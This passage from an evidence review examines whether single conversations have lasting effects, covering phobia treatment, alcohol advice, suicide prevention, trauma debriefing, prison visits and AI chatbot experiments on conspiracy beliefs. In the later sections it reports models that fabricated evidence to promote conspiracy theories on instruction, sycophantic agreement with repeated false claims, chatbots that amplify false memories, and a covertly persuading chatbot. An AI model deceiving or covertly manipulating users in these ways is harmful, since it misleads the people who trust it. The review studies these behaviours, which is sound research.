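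The true size of the effect is also unclear, because the trials relied on people's own reports of their drinking. Someone whose doctor has advised them to cut down has a reason to report drinking less. Three trials also measured a liver enzyme that rises with heavy drinking, and found no significant difference between the groups after a year. Cutting out a pint a week may be too small a change to affect the enzyme, so this doesn't show that people were lying, but their reports are still weaker evidence than the number of steps a child takes towards a dog.

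Newer trials have found smaller effects, with the benefit shrinking by about 2.3 grams for each later year of publication. Kaner and colleagues suggest this is because recent trials have enrolled lighter drinkers, who have less to cut, have more often given the control group some information about alcohol, and have more often taken place in emergency departments.

In the Cochrane review, trials that resembled routine care found a benefit of 27 grams, compared with 14 grams in more tightly controlled trials, though the difference was not statistically significant. These results do not support critics' long-standing worry that the advice works in carefully managed studies but not in ordinary surgeries.

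The worry comes mainly from a large British trial called SIPS. *Screening and brief alcohol intervention in routine primary care in the UK* (Kaner, Drummond and colleagues, 2012) describes how 29 general practices were split into three groups. One gave risky drinkers a leaflet with feedback, another gave five minutes of structured advice and the third offered 20 minutes of counselling. Drinking fell in all three groups, and neither kind of conversation did significantly better than the leaflet, according to *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist*. People who got more counselling did become readier to change, but as in the online programmes for depression, the shift in motivation was not enough to produce a measurable difference in the outcome.

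Every group in SIPS received some intervention, so the three approaches may have been equally effective or equally ineffective, as *Effectiveness of screening and ultra-brief intervention for hazardous drinking in primary care* points out. Asking people about alcohol may itself affect how much they drink. In one trial in the Cochrane review, many participants cut down after the screening questions, before anyone advised them to.

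Brief advice may sometimes make drinking worse. In a Danish trial, binge drinking rose among women who received it. In another trial, young women were especially likely to cut down on heavy drinking, so the Danish result may be due to chance. But only five of the 69 trials reported whether anyone had come to harm, too few to tell how often brief advice does harm.

### After a suicidal crisis

Hospital staff often see a person only once after a suicidal crisis. They commonly use that meeting for *safety planning*, in which the patient and clinician write down what to do if the crisis returns. The plan lists people and places that can distract from suicidal thoughts, people who can help, and professionals and urgent services to contact. The patient can use it later, when thinking clearly is harder.

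In 2020 Stephanie Doupnik and colleagues pooled 14 trials of interventions delivered in a single encounter, with 4,270 patients. Patients who received an intervention had 31% lower odds of a later suicide attempt. If 20 in every 100 comparison patients later attempted suicide, for example, about 15 in every 100 treated patients would. Treated patients also had about three times the odds of attending follow-up care, which would be enough to raise attendance from 50% to 75%. The researchers found no significant reduction in depression, although the estimate was imprecise.

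Some single-encounter interventions involved further contact. The National Institute of Mental Health's *Brief Suicide Prevention Interventions in Acute Care Settings* explains that the interventions also included phone calls, postcards and letters, and that some staff booked appointments or worked with families to make attendance easier. This makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the first conversation.

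A newer and larger review makes the benefit look less certain. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 trials of adults who had already attempted suicide. The odds of another attempt were 28% lower over an average of ten months in the 23 trials that could be pooled for this outcome. A standard adjustment for missing unfavourable trials reduced this to 16%, which was no longer statistically significant, but Homan and colleagues consider the adjustment unreliable when trials differ as much as these did. They also found no clear improvement in attendance at mental health services, though only six trials had usable data.

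Homan and colleagues' data offer little support for their conclusion that these interventions can reduce suicide attempts "even when delivered in a single session". The brief psychological treatments they reviewed averaged about five sessions and did not significantly reduce attempts when analysed separately.

Only four of the 36 trials tested exactly one face-to-face session. Two offered a session of 30 to 60 minutes with no programme of later contacts, and Homan and colleagues list both as ineffective. They list the other two as effective, but in those trials staff contacted patients again, nine times in one and 14 in the other. The World Health Organization ran the trial with nine contacts in low- and middle-income countries. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* reports that this trial found fewer deaths by suicide but no overall effect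 on further attempts. Four trials with different aims cannot settle whether the later contacts matter, but the results fit the idea that they do.

A single contact may still be enough if it comes at the right time. In a French trial listed by Homan and colleagues, a single phone call one month after discharge reduced further suicide attempts, while a single call at three months did not, though this difference could be due to chance.

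Early successes in this field have not always been replicated. The first trial of ASSIP, a Swiss programme that combines three sessions with follow-up letters, found an 80% lower risk of another suicide attempt, but Homan and colleagues list two later trials of the programme as ineffective.

### What a chatbot conversation has in common with these sessions

All three treatments have a narrow target and involve practice or a plan. They differ in who starts the conversation and what happens afterwards.

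| | Phobia session | Alcohol advice | Suicide-prevention session | Ordinary chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Patient or parent seeks treatment | Doctor or nurse raises the subject | Staff offer it after a crisis | User |
| Target | One fear | Weekly drinking | Another suicide attempt | Whatever comes up |
| Practice or plan | Hours of practice | Plan to cut down | Safety plan | Sometimes a plan |
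| Later contact | Not required | Sometimes | Often | Usually only if the user returns |

Alcohol advice is the easiest of the three for a chatbot to copy, since it consists of questions, feedback and a plan. Beyer, Lynch and Kaner (2018), in *Brief Interventions in Primary Care*, found across 57 trials that digital programmes also reduced drinking. Five trials compared them directly with a doctor, nurse or other practitioner and found no difference, but they had only 390 participants in total and could have missed a modest one. These programmes were built to address drinking, whereas a general chatbot may never ask how much the user drinks, especially if the user came to talk about something else.

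A chatbot is worse placed to treat a phobia. It can help someone who is afraid of dogs list their fears and suggest going to a park with dogs, but it usually can't provide a dog, demonstrate how to stroke it or see whether the user has backed away. The user has to approach a dog alone after the conversation, and may not do it.

A chatbot can help someone at risk of suicide write a safety plan, but it usually can't book an appointment, involve the family or have a nurse phone the following week. *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* describes two reviews of self-guided digital programmes, one that found a benefit and another that found too little information to judge.

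The clinicians in these trials also chose the target, or agreed on it with the patient, after an assessment, whereas a chatbot user may choose it alone. Someone who wants to eat far too little also has a specific target, and a chatbot that goes along with it can help them make a detailed plan.

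## One-off sessions that did harm: trauma debriefing and prison visits

Single sessions can also leave people worse off. The best-studied example is *psychological debriefing*, a meeting soon after a traumatic event in which people go over what happened and what they thought and felt. The leader then explains which stress reactions are normal and how to cope with them. Its promoters hoped it would prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include flashbacks, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness.

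Debriefing began in the military and spread to civilian life in the 1980s. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) lists train drivers, rape victims and jurors in disturbing murder trials among the people who received it. Some British police forces made it compulsory, as did banks in Britain and Australia. All this happened before anyone had tested debriefing in good randomised trials.

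### Two trials that found lasting harm

Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, randomly assigned 133 burn patients in Wales to a debriefing or no intervention. The session averaged about 45 minutes and usually took place within a week or so of the burn. Thirteen months later, an interviewer who didn't know who had been debriefed found PTSD in 26% of the debriefed group and 9% of the controls.

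Three versions of this result exist. The second is from Bisson's 2000 thesis on the same trial, *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma*, and the third is from the Cochrane review by Rose and colleagues. An odds ratio above 1 means more PTSD after debriefing.

| Source | PTSD, debriefed | PTSD, controls | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
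| Bisson and colleagues | 16 (26%) | 4 (9%) | Not in the abstract |
| Bisson's thesis | 15 of 57 (26%) | 5 of 46 (11%) | 2.93 (0.98 to 8.80) |
| Rose and colleagues | 36 of 77 (47%) | 14 of 56 (25%) | 2.51 (1.24 to 5.09) |

The Cochrane interval excludes 1, so the result is statistically significant, but the thesis interval just includes 1. The Cochrane counts equal the published cases plus everyone who dropped out, 20 from the debriefed group and 10 from the controls. Many of the dropouts may have been well.

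The groups also differed from the start. The debriefed patients had larger burns (6.3% of the body on average, compared with 4.2%), and 25% of them had been in an accident that injured other people, compared with 4% of the controls. These differences may have been due to chance, but the person recruiting patients also held the list showing which group came next, and so could have influenced the allocation. When Bisson adjusted for both burn size and initial distress, debriefing no longer had a significant effect on symptoms. He concluded that it had most likely made no difference, although he could not rule out harm.

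The outcomes of patients who had PTSD at three months do suggest harm. Ten of the 12 in the debriefed group still had it at 13 months, compared with two of the seven controls. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that if debriefing did harm, it was mainly by preventing people from recovering. The gap in symptoms between the groups also widened. On a 75-point questionnaire, the debriefed group scored 4.2 points worse at three months (−3.3 to 11.6) and 9.9 points worse at 13 months (3.2 to 16.6).

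*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) has the longest follow-up. It covers 106 people admitted to a hospital in Oxford after road accidents, some of whom had an hour's debriefing, mostly within two days. Three years later, the researchers reassessed 61 of them, 30 debriefed and 31 not. The debriefed group had more psychiatric symptoms in general, by 0.08 on the study's transformed scale (0.009 to 0.15). They also reported more disruption to everyday life, by 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 3 (0.26 to 0.97). The two groups did not differ significantly in overall trauma symptoms.

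Debriefing mainly harmed people who were very distressed at the start. Among those in roughly the top quarter for early trauma symptoms, people who weren't debriefed recovered, while those who were still had symptoms three years later. The difference was 0.74 on the transformed scale (0.11 to 1.28). Debriefing seemed to make no difference for the other participants.

That finding rests on only about 17 people, and the debriefed people among them also had worse injuries. Adjusting for injury weakened the result to borderline statistical significance. The debriefed group as a whole also reported more pain after three years, which is a surprising effect for an hour's talk. Mayou and colleagues found that the difference in pain remained after adjusting for injury, but a crude injury score may not capture everything that causes long-term pain after an injury such as a broken leg.

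### The other trials

Rose and colleagues found 15 randomised trials of single-session debriefing, most of poor quality, and could pool the results of nine. In the table, positive effect sizes mean the debriefed group did worse than the controls.

| Outcome | Time after the trauma | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma symptoms | 1–4 months | 0.11 (−0.10 to 0.32) |
| Trauma symptoms | 6–13 months | 0.26 (0.01 to 0.50) |
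| Trauma symptoms | 3 years (Oxford only) | 0.17 (−0.34 to 0.67) |
| Depression | 6–13 months | 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58) |

The average worsening in trauma symptoms at 6 to 13 months comes almost entirely from the burn trial, where the effect was 0.55. The other two trials in the average found effects close to zero (0.06 and 0.09). So the evidence that debriefing does not prevent PTSD is much stronger than the evidence that it causes or prolongs it. Still, both of the trials with the longest follow-up suggested harm.

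### Who is at risk, and why

Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, tested the emotional and educational parts of debriefing separately to see which mattered. They randomly assigned 236 people in Amsterdam, about two weeks after an assault or accident, to one of three groups. The first group relived the event and its emotions in detail but was taught nothing about stress symptoms. The second described the facts, discussed their symptoms and got advice on coping, but skipped the emotional part. The third had no debriefing.

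All three groups improved. Between two weeks and six months after the session, PTSD scores fell by 7.1 points out of 68 after emotional debriefing (4.7 to 9.5), 6.4 after educational debriefing (4.0 to 8.8) and 5.9 with no debriefing (3.6 to 8.2). The groups did not differ significantly in PTSD, anxiety or depression.

But 59 participants started with at least two symptoms of *hyperarousal*, such as being jumpy or unable to sleep. Among them, those who had the emotional debriefing had more PTSD symptoms at six weeks than similar people in the control group (*p* = 0.005). The difference was gone by six months. This was one of several subgroup comparisons, so it could be a fluke, but it fits the Oxford finding that debriefing is worst for the most upset people.

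One possible explanation, suggested by Sijbrandij and colleagues, is that making an agitated person relive the event raises their arousal so much that it disrupts how the memory is stored. Rose and colleagues add that one short session may stir up fear without leaving time for it to subside. In one-session phobia treatment, the child stays at each step until the fear has eased, whereas a debriefing ends when the leader reaches the last stage, even if the person is still frightened.

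Debriefing may also interrupt natural recovery. Most people get better after a trauma without treatment, and putting the event out of mind for a while may help. Mayou and colleagues speculate that their patients may have brooded on the accident because the researcher had told them to talk about it rather than suppress it. If so, the harm came partly from following that advice in the months after the session.

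A third theory is that debriefing teaches people to expect symptoms, so they treat ordinary distress as an illness. The Amsterdam trial counts against this, because the group that learned about symptoms did about as well as the group that had no debriefing. But none of these trials was large enough to settle the question or measured whether people brooded more or expected to fall ill.

### The defence of debriefing

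Defenders of debriefing reply that researchers tested the wrong thing. Jeffrey Mitchell, who published the best-known version in 1983, designed it for groups of emergency workers who had been through the same incident. It took at least two to three hours, followed a strict structure and later became part of a longer programme of support. The Oxford patients were injured and unprepared, and were debriefed individually for about an hour. Mayou and colleagues acknowledge these differences, and Rose and colleagues decline to judge group debriefing.

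The objection is fair, but two trials of group debriefing found no benefit either. In *A randomised controlled trial of group debriefing*, 64 students watched a distressing video of paramedics at a road accident. Half then had a group debriefing, while the other half had tea and biscuits and chatted among themselves. A month later, the two groups did not differ in distress or trauma symptoms. Watching a video is much milder than being in an accident. But Rose and colleagues describe a trial with 1,050 soldiers on a peacekeeping mission, which found no difference between group debriefing, stress education and no intervention.

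The defence therefore casts doubt on whether Mitchell's original method does harm, but it doesn't show that the method works. It is also less relevant to chatbots, because someone who tells a chatbot about an assault is usually alone, may be very agitated, and has no colleagues present who went through the same thing.

Official advice is now firmly against debriefing. NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England, found no benefit for adults or children, individually or in groups, and "some suggestion of worse outcomes than having no treatment" (*Rationale and impact*). It adds that an ineffective session can also do harm by taking the place of a better treatment.

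NICE's *Recommendations* suggest monitoring people with mild symptoms in the first month, with a follow-up contact within the month. For adults with more serious symptoms, they recommend a course of trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, typically 8 to 12 sessions. That therapy also involves going over the memory, so the problem with debriefing can't simply be that people talked about what happened.

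### Prison visits

"Scared Straight" programmes try to frighten people, unlike debriefing, which tries to comfort them. In the 1970s, prisoners serving long sentences in New Jersey began meeting teenagers who had been in trouble, or seemed likely to be, and describing prison to them in brutal detail. A 1978 documentary made the idea famous by reporting that 16 of the 17 teenagers it followed had stayed out of trouble for three months, but it had no comparison group.

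The criminologist Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed the randomised trials of such programmes for Cochrane, most recently in 2013. They found nine American trials with 946 young people, nearly all of them boys, and could pool the results of seven. The odds of offending afterwards were 1.68 times as high among those who had visited a prison as among those who hadn't (1.20 to 2.36). For example, if 30 in every 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 42 would do so after one. The result still held when the reviewers removed the trial with the weakest randomisation and the one with the most dropouts.

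Not all of these programmes were single sessions, however. The table shows four of the trials, which defined offending in different ways.

| Programme | Contact with the prison | Follow-up | Offended, visitors | Offended, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | One visit | 6 months | 41% | 11% |
| Illinois | One visit | 5–15 months | 17% | 12% |
| Michigan (1967) | Two tours | 6 months | 43% | 17% |
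| California | Three days over three weeks | 12 months | 81% | 67% |

Some of the agencies that referred teenagers to the New Jersey trial did not follow the random assignment, which makes its dramatic result less reliable. The difference in Illinois was small enough to be due to chance. Two other trials of a single visit found no harm. A later programme in Michigan made little difference, and in Virginia the later results tended to favour the programme, though many participants had dropped out by then. There is therefore good evidence that prison visits in general increase offending, but weaker evidence that a single visit does.

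Nobody knows why the visits backfire. Some teenagers may have taken the shouting as a challenge, or admired the prisoners. The teenagers also visited with other young people in trouble, who may have influenced them more than the prisoners did. The trials counted offences and did not test these explanations.

### Satisfied and worse off

Many people liked these sessions. In the burn trial, 16 of the 31 patients who answered the question (52%) called their debriefing "definitely useful", but Bisson found that patients' opinion of it was unrelated to how they fared. The Illinois evaluation reported unanimous support for the prison visits among the teenagers, parents and teachers surveyed, although the visits were, if anything, associated with slightly more police contact.

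Most debriefed people felt better a few months later and could reasonably give the session some credit, since they couldn't know whether they would have recovered faster without it. People may also value a session because someone was kind to them, which is a real benefit but a different one from preventing PTSD. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a conversation is safe, including one with the flattering chatbots that users tend to prefer.

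Researchers can detect this kind of harm only if they check for it, and most don't. In 2014, Ulf Jonsson and colleagues examined 132 randomised trials of psychological treatments and found that only 28 (21%) showed any sign of monitoring patients for harm. There seems to be no equivalent count for single-session trials as a whole. The closest figure comes from the trials of brief alcohol advice. Only 7% of them reported on harm, and not all of them tested a single session. The researchers in the depression megastudy found the slight fall in readiness to change only because they had asked about it.

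The debriefing trials were unusual in that their main outcome, PTSD, was also the harm in question. Even so, the harm was not yet clear at three months, when 21% of the debriefed burn patients and 15% of the controls had PTSD, a difference that could easily have been chance. Many single-session trials follow people for three months or less.

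## Conspiracy theories: one conversation that weakens or strengthens belief

Some of the best evidence that one AI conversation can have a lasting effect comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists doubted that a few minutes of counter-evidence could change such beliefs, because they thought people held them to meet needs such as certainty or belonging to a group. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier attempts had failed because the arguments were too general to address each believer's own reasons.

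### Talking believers out of a theory

Researchers ran two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory in their own words, along with the evidence that had convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed this description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone whose rating was below 50.

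A computer then randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of three-round chat with the same model. In the treatment group, the model received the person's theory, reasons and rating, with instructions to argue them out of the theory. These chats took 8.4 minutes on average. In the control group, the model discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better pets. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims about the theories and rated 127 true and one misleading.

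Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment (13.8 to 19.7), and by 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). That is about a fifth of the starting level. In the first experiment, 27.4% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of controls. So most treated participants still believed the theory after the chat, but less firmly.

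The effect sizes were 1.15 and 0.79, far above those of the online programmes for depression, but part of the difference comes from how researchers calculate *d*. Excluding everyone who started below 50 limits the starting ratings to the top half of the scale, which makes the standard deviation small and *d* large. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes a later experiment with the same kind of selection, in which belief fell by 10.9 points, or 0.70 of the standard deviation before the chat but only 0.44 of the standard deviation after it. Points on the scale are therefore safer to compare.

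Costello and colleagues followed up the first experiment after ten days and again after two months. Belief had barely changed since the end of the chat, with an estimated difference of 0.03 points at two months (−2.24 to 2.31). About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, an effect of 12.7 points would remain (9.5 to 15.9), about 76% of the initial effect. *Just the Facts* gives a lower completion rate for the first follow-up, about 78% in both groups, so the 76% may be slightly too high. Still, much more of the effect lasted than after the breakup chat, where roughly half or less remained after a month.

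The conversation also affected beliefs it had not covered. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Average belief in the ones they had not discussed fell by 3.1 points in the treated group but rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, the treated group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, treated participants became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not change significantly, but few had been willing in the first place.

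In 2026 the journal *Science* issued a warning about the study, which it had published. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and the published analysis applied the screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 include 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Independent experiments are valuable here because members of the original team also ran most of the later studies.

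### Other theories and other chatbots

Conspiracy theories about Jews are a harder test because they are centuries old and linked to prejudice. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. One group discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it. A second group chatted with the same model about working from home, and a third only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

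Belief fell 13.1 points more (10.5 to 15.7) after the debunking chat than after the unrelated one, and 9.3 points more than after reading the statement. People who read the statement knew just as well which answer the researchers would like, so wanting to please them can't explain most of the effect. The debunking chat did not change how favourably participants as a whole viewed Jews. But among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, it raised favourability by 7.3 points out of 100 compared with the unrelated chat.

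About 38 days later, 896 participants (73%) answered again. Average belief in the debunking group was 82.3 before the chat, 67.4 straight after it and 70.3 at follow-up, so the group kept 80% of its improvement. However, Rabb and colleagues estimate that only 49% of the original effect remained. The two figures differ mainly because belief in the control group also fell between the chat and the follow-up, much as the controls in the breakup trial caught up. The founding study's claim that belief barely moved after the chat is closer to the 80% figure than to the 49% one.

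There is little evidence to use against a conspiracy theory that is only a few days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments used two versions of Google's Gemini. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told people that he hadn't been murdered.

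| Theory | Chatbot | Fall in belief compared with an unrelated chat | Later measurement of the same belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own, first experiment | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 points | Little change after two months |
| Participant's own, second experiment | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.3 points | None |
| Antisemitic theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 points | 49% of the effect left after 38 days |
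| Attempt on Trump | Gemini Pro 1.5 | 7.0 points | None |
| Killing of Kirk | Gemini Pro 2.5 | 7.5 points | None |

The effect on new theories was about half as large as on old ones. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model used fewer facts than in chats about older theories and more often urged people to wait for reliable information. The chats still reduced belief more than a sheet of 15 checked facts did, by 5.6 points for theories about the Trump shooting and 6.5 points for those about Kirk.

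These experiments did not measure how long the change lasted, but they did test for effects on beliefs about later events. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a second gunman was found near him. People who had the debunking chat had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second attempt would stay hidden from most people. In the Kirk experiment, however, the chat had no significant effect on suspicions about a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks later, so it is uncertain whether the effect carries over to new events.

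In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of chat on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen. One matched its arguments to the person's information and the other to their values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

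### Which part of the conversation matters

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the chat at a time. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the chat to others as a debate. In other versions, they halved the length of the replies or instructed the model to inform people instead of persuading them. Belief fell by 9 to 14 points in each of these versions, compared with 10.9 in the standard one.

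Only one change made a clear difference. When the model had to persuade people without facts or reasoned arguments, it told more stories and appealed more to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. The other versions may still have differed somewhat from the standard one. Each had only about 130 to 160 participants, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect.

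A second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 participants, tested whether reducing belief requires a full conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue, 11.8 after a single message from the model and 1.4 after an unrelated chat, which served as the control. After subtracting the control group's change, the single message had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect (58% to 101%). A single message can therefore produce most of the effect, at least when the person has first explained what they believe and why.

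Knowing that they are talking to an AI makes little difference to how much people change their minds. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with an expert. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points and belief in other dubious ideas by about 6, whichever they were told. For theories about health, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots work even though people know they are AI. People who trust AI change their minds more, but in pooled data from three experiments the effect was still 10.7 points among those with low trust.

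Fitting the evidence to the person probably helps too. Believers in the same theory often have different reasons for it. In the antisemitism study, 60% of the claims that participants made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory came from only one person each. A leaflet can't answer all of these, but a chatbot can respond to whichever one the user raises. This would explain why the chats worked better than the fact sheets, although the two also differed in other ways. None of these experiments compared tailored evidence with equally good untailored evidence in the same format.

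### Why the change outlasts a lift in mood

Costello and colleagues explain the two-month result with an old distinction in the psychology of persuasion. People who think an argument through tend to keep their new opinion, while those swayed by something superficial, such as the speaker's charm, tend to return to their old one. Evidence was important in these chats, which fits that account.

A conclusion is also easier to keep than a better mood. Someone who learns that the white trails behind aeroplanes are condensed water vapour doesn't need an action plan to keep believing it. Daily life is less likely to challenge such a belief, too. A person who leaves a session feeling more capable may fail at something the next morning, but few people come across new evidence about the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

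Another reason is that distressed people in a control group tend to catch up with the treated group, whereas conspiracy beliefs seem more stable, though the antisemitism study suggests that they also weaken somewhat over a month.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them directly. The experiments in *Just the Facts* measured belief only right after the chat, so they show that evidence makes the immediate change larger, but not whether it makes the change last longer.

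### Arguing people into a theory

Participants in the debunking studies could not easily check what the model told them during the chat. If they changed their minds because the evidence looked convincing, false evidence might work just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

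Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages, and the median conversation lasted between 5 and 10 minutes. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

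| Experiment | Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, restricted to accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

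In the first two experiments, the models raised belief about as well as they lowered it. The safeguards on the standard version of GPT-4o made little difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

The experiments had no control group, so these figures compare beliefs before and after the conversation. In the first experiment, participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, so the gap of about 26 points between them is a fair comparison. Dividing that gap between the conversations that strengthened belief and those that weakened it requires assuming that participants' beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same. That assumption is reasonable over a few minutes, since people who discussed cats and dogs in the earlier studies hardly changed their ratings.

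Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory than when it argued for one, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Promoting a theory mostly convinced people that it might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it.

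People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Politics, religion and age made no clear difference. In the first two experiments, participants thought the model made stronger arguments and gave them more new information when promoting a theory than when debunking one. But across all four experiments, ratings were somewhat higher for debunking once the researchers excluded conversations where the model had not followed its instructions.

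### Correction and the missing follow-up

Everyone whom a model had tried to mislead received a correction before leaving. They were given a written notice that the AI might have used false information, and then a fresh copy of GPT-4o with the full transcript rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government was using chemicals from planes to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and fell to 10% after the correction.

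The correction protected the participants, but it also means that nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The experiments show that a single conversation can change a belief for the worse, but not that the change lasts, so they can't refute the repeated-exposure assumption on their own.

The debunking studies give some reason to think an increase in belief would last. Much of the change in people's opinions remained one or two months later, and the models seem to use the same method in both directions. But people are more likely to come across good evidence against a false belief than a true one, for instance when they look up a source the chatbot made up. The correction in these experiments was also unusually favourable because it came within minutes, included an admission of the deception and addressed the exact claims the person had just read. Someone whom a chatbot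 misleads at home may never get such a correction.

### Accuracy rules and refusals

In the third experiment, a prompt requiring GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments made it much less effective at misleading people. The share of false claims in its arguments for a conspiracy theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the increase in belief shrank from 11.9 to 4.6 points. Debunking worked about as well as before.

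Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, because the model often ended up arguing against it. When the model did promote the theory, it still had 64% of its earlier effect. It could do this with true statements, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find little to object to.

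GPT-5.2 behaved this way without the extra instruction. In the fourth experiment, it followed the order to promote a theory in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. People assigned to GPT-5.2 ended up believing the theory 14 points less. The three other models in that experiment mostly complied, and between 41% and 89% of the claims they made in favour of the theories were false. All four were among the most advanced models of early 2026, so how easily a chatbot can be made to promote conspiracy theories depends on its developer's choices as well as its capabilities.

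### What people would say in public

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one against it rose by 22.2 points.

Promoting a theory had much less effect on posts. The share of participants who would publish a supportive post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance. It rose by 4.1 points with Gemini, which was clearly not significant, and fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately suspect, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Nobody published these posts,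 so the results are evidence only of intentions.

### Misleading people by accident

The researchers in these experiments told the models which side to take. Ordinary chatbots usually have no such instructions, but they sometimes confirm false claims anyway. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test that repeatedly presented seven models with one false claim during a chat. The most resistant model agreed with it in 0.08% of its replies and the least resistant in 12.3%, and some changed their answer from one reply to the next. Users may not notice such errors. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that researchers at Penn State University found people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even when its information is wrong.

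A conversation can also distort memory. Psychologists have long known that misleading information after an event can create false memories of it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports an experiment with simulated witness interviews lasting 10 to 20 minutes. Immediately afterwards, people who talked to a chatbot based on a language model had about three times as many false memories as the control group. They also had significantly more than people who filled in a survey or used a chatbot with a fixed script, and they were more confident in these memories.

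## Political views: one open conversation against eight weeks of covert argument

The conspiracy experiments measured the effect of one conversation, but none compared it with weeks of ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Another used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation openly meant to persuade them.

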